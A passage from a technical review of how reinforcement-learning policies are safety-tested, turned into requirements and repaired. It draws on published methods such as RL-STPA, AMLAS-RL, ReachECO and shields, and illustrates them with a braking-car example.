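The bound does not include the number of rollouts, so the guarantee would be the same after one rollout as after a million. The guarantee depends almost entirely on its assumptions, and checking the one about the graph would require knowing the unsafe runs in advance.

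### Generating states near the edge of the known safe region

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* uses its two estimated barrier functions to decide where a policy needs more training. One encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other encloses a less cautious one. States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe".

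The method produces such states by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and can turn new numbers back into observations. The program picks points between the boundaries and turns them into observations. A generated image is not a complete simulator state, so an expert has to set up a matching situation, or the program looks for starting states whose recorded runs led to something similar. The policy then trains from those starts.

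The researchers used 1,000 runs to bound the probability of a safety violation before and after this second round of training. The table compares these bounds with those after ordinary training of the same length and after curriculum adversarial training, an alternative method that deliberately disturbs the policy.

| Task | Before | After targeted training | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
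|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

Targeted training clearly helped more than additional ordinary training, but the violation rate could still be as high as 18%, which is far from safe. The bounds add little, because counting violations in 1,000 runs would give the overall rate to within about five percentage points at the same confidence. The list of states that need practice is more useful to an engineer.

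### Could any policy have avoided the harm?

Some of the failing runs that a search returns were unavoidable under any policy. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a car that is hit by an object through no fault of the policy with a car that accelerates towards a wall. Its method separates the two kinds of failure in three steps.

Fuzzing finds an unsafe run. The policy selects each action, and the fuzzing program selects one of that action's possible outcomes, favoring those closest to harm.

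An **oracle**, a program that judges test results, then takes a state from that run and searches for a different policy that avoids harm from there on, whatever happens. If one exists, the harm was avoidable. The fastest oracle, TarjanSafe, decided most cases in a fraction of a second, partly because it can stop as soon as it finds a loop in which the system stays safe forever.

In **fault localisation**, the program works backwards along the run to find the decision that took the system from a state where safety could be guaranteed to one where it could not. If a car accelerates towards a wall, for example, turning a corner 27 steps earlier was not the mistake, even though the harm was still avoidable then.

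Jain and colleagues applied this to neural-network policies for tasks such as driving a truck along a line without passing either end. The program found at least one fault in 86% of unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. In the other runs, either no policy could have guaranteed safety from the start, or the program ran out of time or memory. The program can also check whether changing at most one decision per run would be enough to make the policy safe, which helps engineers judge how large a repair they need.

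This definition ignores probabilities, which matters for the braking car. Only Far allows guaranteed safety, so the only fault is keeping speed there. Keeping speed in Close does not count, because even braking might end in a crash. If the transition probabilities are known, one can instead calculate how much each decision raises the minimal risk:

| State | Action taken | Minimal risk | Risk of that action | Added risk | Chance of getting there from Far | Contribution |
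|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | keep speed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Near | brake | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Close | keep speed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.1, the whole avoidable risk from Far. Half comes from not braking early and half from the mistake in Close.

If a crash was avoidable, engineers need to specify what the policy should do at the point of the fault. If no policy could have avoided the crash, even from the start of the run, retraining will not help. Engineers then have to restrict where the system operates, improve its brakes or sensors, or make the crash less severe.

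When a simulator is too complex for an exact oracle, a second policy can be used instead of the oracle. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if an independently trained policy completed the same test. Their second policy for CARLA failed in 2.5% of random tests, so they may have discarded some genuine mistakes by the policy under test.

### What an empty search proves

If random tests all pass, they put an upper bound on the failure probability, but a guided search that finds no failures does not, because its tests do not come from the usual distribution and each depends on earlier results. On one Mountain-Car policy, MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests, while G-Model needed over 96,000 on average. Kang and colleagues also found that different methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions. It therefore makes sense to combine several methods and reserve part of the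 budget for random tests, which can support a bound.

Testers also report coverage, the share of possible situations that the tests reached. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents CureFuzz, divides each variable into intervals and counts the combinations visited. This soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A CARLA test consists of 66 numbers, so ten intervals for each give 10⁶⁶ combinations, while random testing completed about 2,400 runs in 12 hours.

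*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes less demanding measures. One counts only combinations of a few variables at a time. If all intervals are equally likely, 1,000 random tests cover nearly every combination of two CARLA variables but only about 63% of the combinations of three. A high score for pairs is therefore easy to achieve and doesn't show whether the tests would find failures that need three conditions at once. Another measure counts pairs of states and actions. For the braking car, it cannot exceed three out of six because the policy always takes the same action in each state.

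Coverage is also a poor guide to failures. MDPFuzz originally steered testing towards uncovered situations, but Kang and colleagues cite a replication in which simpler versions often found more failures. Low coverage shows that testing is incomplete, but a policy can still be unsafe when coverage is high, since a single dangerous state can lie in an interval that counts as covered.

### Failures outside the operating conditions

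A search that may change anything can always produce failures. If testers disable the car's brakes, every policy that leaves Far crashes, so the crashes don't reveal the mistake in Close. Zolfagharian and colleagues make a similar objection to adversarial attacks, which alter what a policy observes. These attacks often create unrealistic states and test how well the policy resists interference rather than whether it meets its requirements in normal use.

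The risk of finding unrealistic failures is greatest when the search can intervene during a run. DeepCollision, one of the tools that *Gimitest* describes, trains a second agent to change the surroundings while the policy is driving. Lin, Meng and Zheng avoid this problem by changing only the starting conditions, and Jain and colleagues avoid it by choosing only outcomes that their model allows. Both restrictions make failures more credible, but they also exclude real disturbances that the testers left out of the simulator or the model.

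Researchers disagree about which tests are valid even for a simple task. Kang and colleagues excluded Mountain-Car tests that start at the bottom of the valley with no speed because they considered them invalid. Lin, Meng and Zheng treated almost the same start as the hardest valid test and checked that another policy could pass it. Engineers therefore need to write down the operating conditions, and how often each occurs, before the search. A wet road that triples a car's chance of sliding belongs in the tests if the car will drive in rain. Engineers can set aside failures under conditions the system will never meet, but they must weight the remaining failures by how likely their starting conditions are.

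## How do findings about states become safety requirements?

All the methods so far start from a set of unsafe states. Zolfagharian and colleagues define an unsafe state as one that violates a safety requirement. The safety requirements that engineers write after studying a policy's states belong to a different level, so the process isn't circular. People first decide which harm the system must prevent and how much risk they accept. The analysis then shows in which states the controller can still prevent the harm and what it has to do there, which people could not know in advance.

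### Losses and hazards come from people

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, distinguishes these levels. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas begin with losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but the wind direction is not, because the plant's designers cannot control it.

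Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. "Aircraft experiences an unsafe state" is a recursive definition, and analysts who start from it struggle with the later steps. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" describes a condition that someone can check. Inverting this condition gives a requirement for the whole system that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

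The next level is the controller. For each command, analysts look for contexts in which it would cause a hazard

- if the controller does not give it,
- if the controller gives it,
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Engineers can also reverse each of these unsafe control actions to get a requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives the pattern "Controller X shall provide CMD Y when D", with a matching "shall not" form. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, an aircraft's automatic brake must engage within "TBD seconds" after touchdown, where TBD means "to be determined". Findings about states can supply the missing number. For a learned policy, engineers can run simulations from many states to find out how late braking can start and still work.

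### From hazards to operating limits: RL-STPA

Ordinary STPA examines commands that pass between identifiable components. A neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements has no such components, so *RL-STPA* divides the mission into parts instead of the controller. The team behind it worked through a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest:

1. **Purpose.** The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, not reaching the destination and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. One resulting requirement is to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.
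2. **Subtasks.** The mission consists of take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The policy learns the whole mission at once, over 20 million steps, but the team tests each subtask separately.
3. **Unsafe actions.** For obstacle avoidance, the drone may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late or react too weakly.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The team varies conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays, then looks for patterns in the failures.
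5. **Requirements.** The results lead to operating limits and to changes in training.
6. **Countermeasures.** The team retrains the policy and repeats the analysis from the second step.

The published results cover obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs per condition. The last column adds the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Success | Failure rate could be as high as |
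|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 28% |

The team concluded that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. An operator can easily check such a limit, but 20 runs are weak evidence for it. The drone failed once at 4.5 m/s, and its true failure rate there could be more than one in five.

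The drone also broke the separation requirement in the easiest condition, with one tree and no wind, so it is not yet safe by that standard. It reached the other side every time but sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The success rate doesn't reflect these violations because it counts only losses, whereas the requirement concerns a hazard and exists to leave a margin before a loss.

In their September 2025 slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report the same success rates of 100%, 90% and 55%, but say that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the first case. They also describe the 55% case as heavy wind, whereas the 2026 paper reports 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind.

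According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%. The paper describes this retraining, with 3 million steps at each wind level and a new penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but leaves its results to future work. The slides don't include the wind speed or the number of runs used to measure the 95% rate. If both success rates come from 20 runs at 9 m/s, the improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it would not justify flying at 18 m/s.

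The analysis attributes most failures to avoidance that was too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong. It does not determine the distance and speed at which the drone has to start turning, so the equivalent of "TBD seconds" is still unspecified. Rollouts from a range of distances and speeds could supply that number.

### Requirements before training: AMLAS-RL and SAFE-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). In AMLAS-RL, engineers set the requirements before training and use tests to check them, whereas RL-STPA obtains its operating limits from tests of a trained policy.

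The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to find its way past an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. Its energy lasts for 250 steps. A hazard study found that about 20 steps in the zones put the cargo at substantial risk. The vehicle therefore has three requirements:

- It must reach its destination before the energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It must not spend more than 20 steps in the zones.
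- It must not hit the obstacle with a probability above 0.1.

The requirements stage translates such demands into a form the developers of the learned component can use. For a component that only detects objects, this would mean working out how many missed objects and false detections the system can tolerate. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so all three requirements carry over unchanged. The engineers only mark the second and third as conflicting with the goal of arriving, so that the reward designers know which trade-offs to expect.

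None of the three requirements tells the vehicle what to do in a particular state. This is deliberate, on the grounds that safe behaviour is hard to define for single pairs of states and actions and that engineers should look at sequences of steps. The tests nevertheless led to a finding about states:

| Test | Reached the destination | Average steps in the zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
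| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 runs | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

When the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it does not meet the first two requirements. The longer time in the zones is a clearer sign of a problem than the shortfall in arrivals, which may be chance because a result from 250 runs is uncertain by about six percentage points. An arrival rate of 60.2% over 1,000 runs is also too uncertain to establish that the true rate is at least 60%.

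The second requirement also applies to every mission, while the tests give only an average. If one mission in eight spent 120 steps in the zones and the others spent none, the average would be 15, but those missions would still break the requirement. To check the requirement, engineers would have to count the missions that exceed 20 steps.

The recommended response is to revisit the training and test plans. Engineers could also add an operating limit that forbids starting within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, but that limit would not help if the vehicle gets that close during a mission.

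Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) take a third approach in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their framework, SAFE-RL, sets three goals and gives developers a list of questions to answer. They demonstrate the framework on three applications for small drones. Question 16 is whether the system highlights critical states for the human who oversees it. Answering it can lead to a requirement for the display instead of the policy. The question is a useful reminder, but developers need an analysis like those in earlier sections to know which states to highlight.

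### The forms a requirement can take

A single system often needs several forms of requirement. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A separate safety filter changes the network's commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft a minimum distance from the piloted one and inside the test range. If a quantity such as speed or roll leaves its permitted range, a monitor switches off the experimental controller and a safety pilot on board takes over.

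| Form | For the braking car | In a published case |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | The car must not enter Close. | The aircraft must stay inside the test range. |
| Required action in a region | The car must brake in Close. | The automatic brake must engage during the landing roll. |
| Bound on failure probability | At most 1% of approaches may end in a crash. | At most 10% of the delivery vehicle's missions may end in a collision. |
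| Operating limit | The car must not drive on wet roads. | The delivery drone must not fly in winds above 4.5 m/s. |
| Handover trigger | An emergency brake takes over in Near. | The safety pilot takes over when the aircraft leaves its permitted range. |

A monitor can detect a breach of most of these requirements while the system is running. It cannot do this for a bound on failure probability, because a single crash or safe run does not show whether the system meets the bound. Engineers therefore often set a bound for the whole system and derive the other forms of requirement from it.

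Forbidding a region is useful only if the controller can stay out of it. The braking car, for example, cannot reliably avoid Close once it is in Near. A handover trigger must also leave the backup enough time to act. If the emergency brake works no better than the car's own, handing over in Close is too late half the time.

Some requirements allow short violations. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft safety constraints. One is that within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the following aircraft should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the other's tail. In symbols,

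d < 500 ⟹ (s > 50) ∧ (|θ| < 90°)

where d is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, s is the gap between nose and tail, and θ is the angle from directly behind the lead aircraft. Another soft constraint keeps the aircraft out of the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. Passing through it quickly may do no harm, but staying there can cause a loss of control. The designers use such constraints in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations. The delivery vehicle's limit of 20 steps handles the same problem with a number.

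Before a program can check a requirement, someone has to write it as a formula. Rieder and colleagues use a temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps." It is easy to make mistakes in this step. In the printed formulas for the delivery vehicle, the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so as written, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. One formula by Hobbs and colleagues includes a closing speed but omits the limit of 10 feet per second given in the text. A simple precaution is to test each formula on one run that clearly breaks the requirement and one that clearly meets it.

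### From flagged states to a readable condition

An analysis may flag thousands of states, but a requirement needs a condition that people can read and sensors can measure. Engineers first have to remove irrelevant failures from the data. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) presents a method that sends a failure to requirements analysis only if the run broke a requirement and occurred under conditions the system is meant to handle. A failure under other conditions shows that an assumption about the environment did not hold.

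The next step is to choose the quantities that the condition will use. Suppose a car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. It needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 6.25 metres at 10 m/s and 25 metres at 20 m/s. A rule to brake within 25 metres of an obstacle protects the fast car but makes the slow one stop almost 19 metres too early. A decision tree that compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number can only approximate the right boundary in steps. If the program may also use the stopping distance, it needs only one condition, which is to brake when the distance to the obstacle is no more than v²/16 plus a margin.

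In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in conventional control software for a satellite. When the satellite already points in almost the right direction, the software should hardly turn one of the wheels that rotate it. The software broke this requirement for some inputs. The researchers and the satellite's engineers worked out the condition under which the requirement holds, a ten-term formula combining rotation speeds and wheel momentum.

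EPIcuRus is a tool that automatically learns conditions under which a requirement holds. It generates tests, records which ones pass, proposes a condition that separates passing tests from failing ones, and uses a model checker to check whether the requirement always holds under that condition. An evaluation compared three ways of proposing conditions on 32 combinations of requirements and input types. Genetic programming, a genetic algorithm that works on formulas, found a provably correct condition in 31 cases, decision trees in 26 and random search in 22.

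For learned policies, *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a similar loop. Its tool, REGUARD, learns rules that each prescribe one correction under conditions defined relative to the controller's normal operation. For a controller that chooses the quality of streamed video, a rule might apply when little video remains in the buffer or downloads are unusually slow. REGUARD then searches for failures with the new rules in place, because the worst failures can hide others. It adds what it finds to the data and relearns all the rules from scratch, so that patches don't accumulate.

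The controller must also be able to evaluate the condition when it makes a decision. The rules that Zolfagharian and colleagues extract with STARLA describe whole runs, such as runs that never pass through a state with room to recover. Such a rule helps explain a failure, but nobody can apply it until the run is over. The decision trees of Rieder and colleagues refer to the present state, so they avoid this problem.

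### Too wide or too narrow?

A condition for when the car must brake is too narrow if it leaves out dangerous states, and too wide if it makes the car brake where it could safely continue. The consequences are reversed for an operating limit, because one that is too wide lets the system run in conditions it cannot handle.

A stricter threshold for predicting failure gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) tests a rule that uses a score for each goal's surroundings to predict which goals an agent will usually fail to reach. At the strictest threshold, every predicted failure was real, but the rule missed many others. So even if a rule is right about every state it selects, that is no evidence that the states it leaves out are safe.

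Engineers can check both sides of the boundary with rollouts:

- **Too narrow?** Start runs just outside the condition, with the rule in force. If the failure probability there is above the accepted risk, the condition has to grow.
- **Too wide?** Start runs just inside the condition, with the rule switched off. If the failure probability is acceptable even so, the rule is not needed there.

The second check applies only to the policy under test, so a rule that looks unnecessary now may be needed after retraining. Data from only one side of the boundary can also mislead. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) warns that a condition learned only from successful runs may fit little beyond those runs. Its main method therefore learns from both successful and unsuccessful runs and tests each proposed condition for counterexamples.

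More precise conditions can also be harder to prove. Gaaloul and colleagues found that the more complex a condition is, the less often a model checker can decide whether it is correct. When they prioritized proof, EPIcuRus took about six hours to find conditions for the satellite that were correct but simpler than the real one. They got a result close to what the engineers had written, but without a proof, when they prioritized covering as many acceptable inputs as possible.

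When a safety condition flags an action, it can be hard to tell whether the action is dangerous or the condition is too broad, as a medical case shows. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions in sepsis treatment. One is to give no vasopressors and at most 20 millilitres of fluid per hour to a patient whose mean blood pressure is below 55. In hospital records, doctors did this in 53.7% of the 29,089 cases with blood pressure that low.

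Either doctors often make this mistake, or the condition includes patients who did not need the treatment. Festor and colleagues found that these decisions were more common for less severely ill patients, and suggested that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A condition that also included severity might separate patients who needed the treatment from those who did not. Since there is no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison of doctors and policy over a range of thresholds.

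They then retrained their treatment policy with a reward penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made such decisions in 2.2% of all cases. The original policy recommended them in 20,079 cases (2.0%) and the retrained one in 18,929 (1.9%), a reduction of only about 6%. A shield would more directly enforce a requirement that the system never recommend these treatments.

### A requirement for the braking car

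Suppose people accept a crash in at most 1% of approaches to an obstacle. The analysis flagged the state Close, where the policy keeps its speed and always crashes, so the obvious requirement is that the controller shall brake when the car is in Close.

This is correct but not sufficient, because a car starting at Far would still fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times the target. No rule that starts at Near can do better, because the car would already be taking the best action in both Near and Close. The requirement therefore has to apply at Far, where the car can still stop without risk.

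| Requirement | Failure probability from Far | Approaches in which the car continues past Far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | all |
| Brake in Close | 0.05 | all |
| Brake in Near and Close | 0.05 | all |
| Brake in Far | 0 | none |

The last rule meets the target, but the car never gets any closer to the obstacle. To see how much progress the target allows, let q be the share of approaches in which the car brakes in Far. If it also brakes in Close, the target requires

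(1 − q) × 0.05 ≤ 0.01

so q must be at least 0.8, and the car may continue in one approach out of five. Without the rule for Close, the risk of continuing is 0.1, and the car may continue in only one out of ten. Correcting the mistake in Close is therefore worthwhile even though it doesn't meet the target by itself.

Nobody would want a car that decides at random when to stop. A better requirement would let it continue when the conditions are good. If x is the chance of sliding from Near into Close, the risk of continuing is 0.5x, which meets the target when x is at most 0.02. The requirements could then read:

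- The controller shall brake in Far unless the chance of sliding from Near into Close is at most 2%.
- The controller shall brake in Near and in Close.

Engineers could also place a requirement on the hardware. If an improved brake stopped the car from Close nine times out of ten, the risk would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the car could always continue past Far. Given the finding about Close, the people who bear the costs and risks have to choose between less progress, better roads and better brakes.

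The target must state its unit, such as risk per approach, because a car with a 1% risk of crashing per approach has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 approaches. The design also needs to be safer than the target, or it will probably fail its acceptance test. If the test requires 299 approaches without a crash, a car with a risk of exactly 1% passes only 5% of the time, while one with a risk of 0.1% passes 74% of the time.

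Stopping early may also create dangers that the model leaves out, such as a collision with the car behind. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) warns that too many safety constraints can make a system less safe overall. Before adopting the rule for Far, engineers would have to add traffic behind the car to the model and recalculate the risk.

### Trials with practising engineers

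There is little evidence that these methods help working engineers. The RL-STPA team demonstrated its method on its own simulated drone and says that dividing a mission into subtasks still relies heavily on expert knowledge. The delivery vehicle in the AMLAS-RL example is also simulated, though its developers plan a demonstration with a physical robot. Two co-authors and one outside expert tried out SAFE-RL.

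Practitioners contributed more in other fields. Hobbs and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, interviewed stakeholders to collect scenarios that could lead to hazards, but their flight test was hypothetical. Gaaloul and colleagues compared their results with a condition that satellite engineers wrote by hand, which is the most direct check of the step from test results to a readable condition. The comparison covered only one satellite component, which was not a learned policy.

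None of these trials compared engineers who had a list of safety-critical states with engineers who did not. In a fairly simple experiment, two groups, one with the list and one without, could write requirements for the same trained policy. Researchers could then enforce each set in the simulator and count the remaining failures and unnecessary stops.

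## When a policy breaks a requirement, which of the two should change?

If the braking car is required to brake in Close but its policy keeps speed there, the policy is at fault, because a better action was available. But suppose the requirement allowed a crash in at most 1% of approaches and applied to cars already in Near. Even the best policy crashes from Near in 5% of runs, so retraining could not fix the violation.

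Engineers can retrain the policy, repair it in a few states, add a shield, narrow the operating conditions or rewrite the requirement. To choose, they need to know whether the requirement captures the hazard, whether any policy could meet it from the states where it applies, and whether the policy could have avoided the failure.

| Finding | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy often breaks the requirement without any danger | The requirement | A slow car needs 6 metres to stop but has to brake 25 metres away |
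| Harm occurs although the policy meets the requirement | The requirement | The car brakes in Close, as required, and still crashes half the time |
| No policy can meet the requirement from some states | The operating conditions, the hardware or the point from which the requirement applies | A 1% limit on crashes from Near |
| A better action was available | The policy | The car keeps its speed in Close |

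A single crash does not show that the policy is wrong. Engineers can check how much each action raised the minimal risk, or use an oracle that searches for a policy that would have avoided the harm.

### Retraining on the failures

More training of the same kind seldom corrects a mistake in a rare state. Counterexample-guided repair therefore alternates between finding starts from which the policy fails, called counterexamples, and changing the policy until it no longer fails from any of them. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, adapted this idea to reinforcement learning. Their program looks for the policy with the highest expected return for which

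V(s₀) ≥ 0 for every counterexample s₀

V is a safety critic that estimates the lowest safety score in the coming run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. With the critic, the program doesn't have to simulate every candidate policy. But the critic may rate a dangerous start as safe, and then training won't correct the policy for that start. The program therefore corrects the critic first, then the policy, and repeats both steps until no counterexamples remain.

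Repairing the policy this way can go on forever. After the policy improves, the critic may stop rating the old behaviour as dangerous, and the policy may return to it. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They did not test the method, and even with this remedy it is not guaranteed to finish in general.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested a related loop on decision-tree policies. Its verification tool encloses all reachable states in boxes or similar shapes and returns the regions where the policy may break the requirement. The program traces these regions back, by ten steps in Cart-Pole, because training would be useless if it started after the failure had already happened. Half of the new training runs start from the earlier states, and the other half start as usual so that the policy does not get worse at the rest of the task.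 For the braking car, starting half the runs in Close would raise the share of runs that include Close from 10% to 55%.

In Cart-Pole, VESPA raised the average number of steps that could be proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of the 200 that the requirement covers. Without counterexamples, the same loop needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. In a version of Mountain-Car where the requirement is to reach the hilltop within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs of the method ended with a policy that provably meets it. This result shows that the policy succeeds at the task, not that it avoids harm.

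König and colleagues also found that a high return is weak evidence of safety. None of the Cart-Pole policies with a nearly perfect return passed verification for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps. Some of these failures may occur because the boxes also contain states that the policy never reaches.

### Repairing only a few states

Retraining can change a policy's actions everywhere, including in states where they were correct. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes ReachECO, a program that changes only selected actions in controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. The researchers used networks that can be trained by the usual methods and converted exactly into a digital circuit.

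Blocking the last action before a failure is often not enough, because a car may already be too fast for braking to help. ReachECO therefore searches backwards:

1. **Look ahead.** From the starting region, the program computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach, including states between two decisions.
2. **Find a failure.** It stops when an action could lead to an unsafe state or into a region from which it has already proved that failure is unavoidable.
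3. **Search for a way out.** It looks for another action that avoids this. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe plan that is one step longer.
4. **Combine the repairs.** Two failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, preferring small changes to the original controller.
5. **Check again.** The program resumes the analysis at the earliest step that the changes affect.

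A safe plan has to cover every possible outcome. In symbols, the third step looks for

∃a₀ ∀B₁ ∃a₁ ∀B₂ ∃a₂ …

This means there is a safe action a₀ such that, for every box B₁ it could lead to, there is another safe action a₁, and so on.

For the braking car, repairing only the last step would make it brake in Close, and half of the crashes would remain. A search like ReachECO's, which ignores probabilities, would find that neither action in Close is certain to prevent a crash. It would go back to Near, where braking may still lead to Close, and then to Far, where braking always works. Making the car brake in Far would prevent every crash, but the car would never get past Far. The repaired policy would still make the car keep its speed in Close. This does no harm while every run starts in Far, but the safety certificate would not cover a car that starts in Close.

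The most detailed test used adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the slower car in front. The next table compares ReachECO with other ways of changing a controller. Some methods received a list of all dead ends, the states in which braking can no longer prevent a collision, while others received only the information that a collision is unsafe.

| Method | Knows the dead ends | Proved safe | Share of actions changed |
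|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same type of controller | yes | yes | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ordinary neural network | yes | yes | 47.8% |
| Patch added to an ordinary neural network | yes | could not be checked | 1.2% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning, ordinary neural network | no | no | 41.4% |

ReachECO made all five controllers safe for an unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds per controller without the list of dead ends and 2 seconds with it. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. After 200,000 further steps of reinforcement learning, every controller still failed in some test runs, and some earned much less reward than before. The comparison is not quite even, because the ordinary networks started out safer.

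In a docking task that takes more than 850 steps, ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes. Another had passed every test run but needed new actions in five cells. The third had failed in about a quarter of runs from the starting region and needed new actions in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total.

In a third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which is still consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.3%. But the analysis found a possible collision after three steps, and ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The simulated runs rarely reached some of these cells, so the changes may prevent rare crashes or may only correct for boxes that are too large.

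If the search gets back to the starting states without finding a repair, ReachECO returns "unknown". If it has tried every action, "unknown" means no controller with the same cells can pass this analysis, either because the requirement is unachievable from some starting states or because the boxes are too coarse. In the cruise control test, the researchers avoided unachievable starts by choosing only states from which braking can still prevent a collision.

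Trying every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible as plans get longer. Some repairs in the cruise control test needed 11 or more steps, and with 11 possible actions at each step, there are about 285 billion 11-step sequences. For the larger starting region without known dead ends, the program therefore tried only full braking. All three systems also have few dimensions, and ReachECO needs to know their equations of motion.

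### Adding a shield

A shield leaves the policy unchanged, which is useful when nobody can retrain the policy or when a requirement must always hold. A repair like ReachECO's is similar to a small built-in shield, but it needs no calculations or backup controller during operation.

A shield that limits the risk of each decision can still allow a high risk over a whole run. *RECREG* solves this by dividing the accepted risk ε into a budget for each step, so that

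ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε

At step t, the task policy may act only if taking its action and then switching to a backup policy trained for safety has a risk below the limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The robot in the earlier example can either stop for good or carry on with a 5% chance of an accident at each step. If an accepted risk of 20% is split equally over 20 steps, the limit is 1% per step, so the shield stops the robot immediately. This is overcautious, because the robot could carry on for four steps with a total risk of 18.5%.

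The guarantee holds only if the backup policy can meet the limit from every starting state, so a shield cannot help when the requirement is unachievable. With a limit of 1%, for example, the braking car could start in Far but not in Near.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield may also hide the loss of safe behaviour after retraining. Engineers should therefore test the policy both with and without its shield.

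### Changing the specification

Some tools change the description of the task instead of the policy. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which works with descriptions made up of stages. In each stage, the agent has to reach a target region without leaving a permitted one. If the trained policy fails a stage too often, AutoSpec tries up to four changes:

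- It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs failed from the permitted region.
- It adds a waypoint between the start and the target.
- It keeps only the starting states of the stage from which runs tend to succeed.
- It adds a detour through another region in the description.

These changes mostly refine task goals. The only one that tightens a safety condition is removing places from the permitted region. In a test with a dangerous narrow passage, that change raised the success rate from 30% to 75% because the agent learned to take a longer but wider route. In another test, excluding a trap from the target region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In a maze of 100 rooms, several changes together raised it from nearly zero to about 60%. AutoSpec needs successful runs to learn from, so it could not help another learning algorithm that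 never completed some stages of the same maze task.

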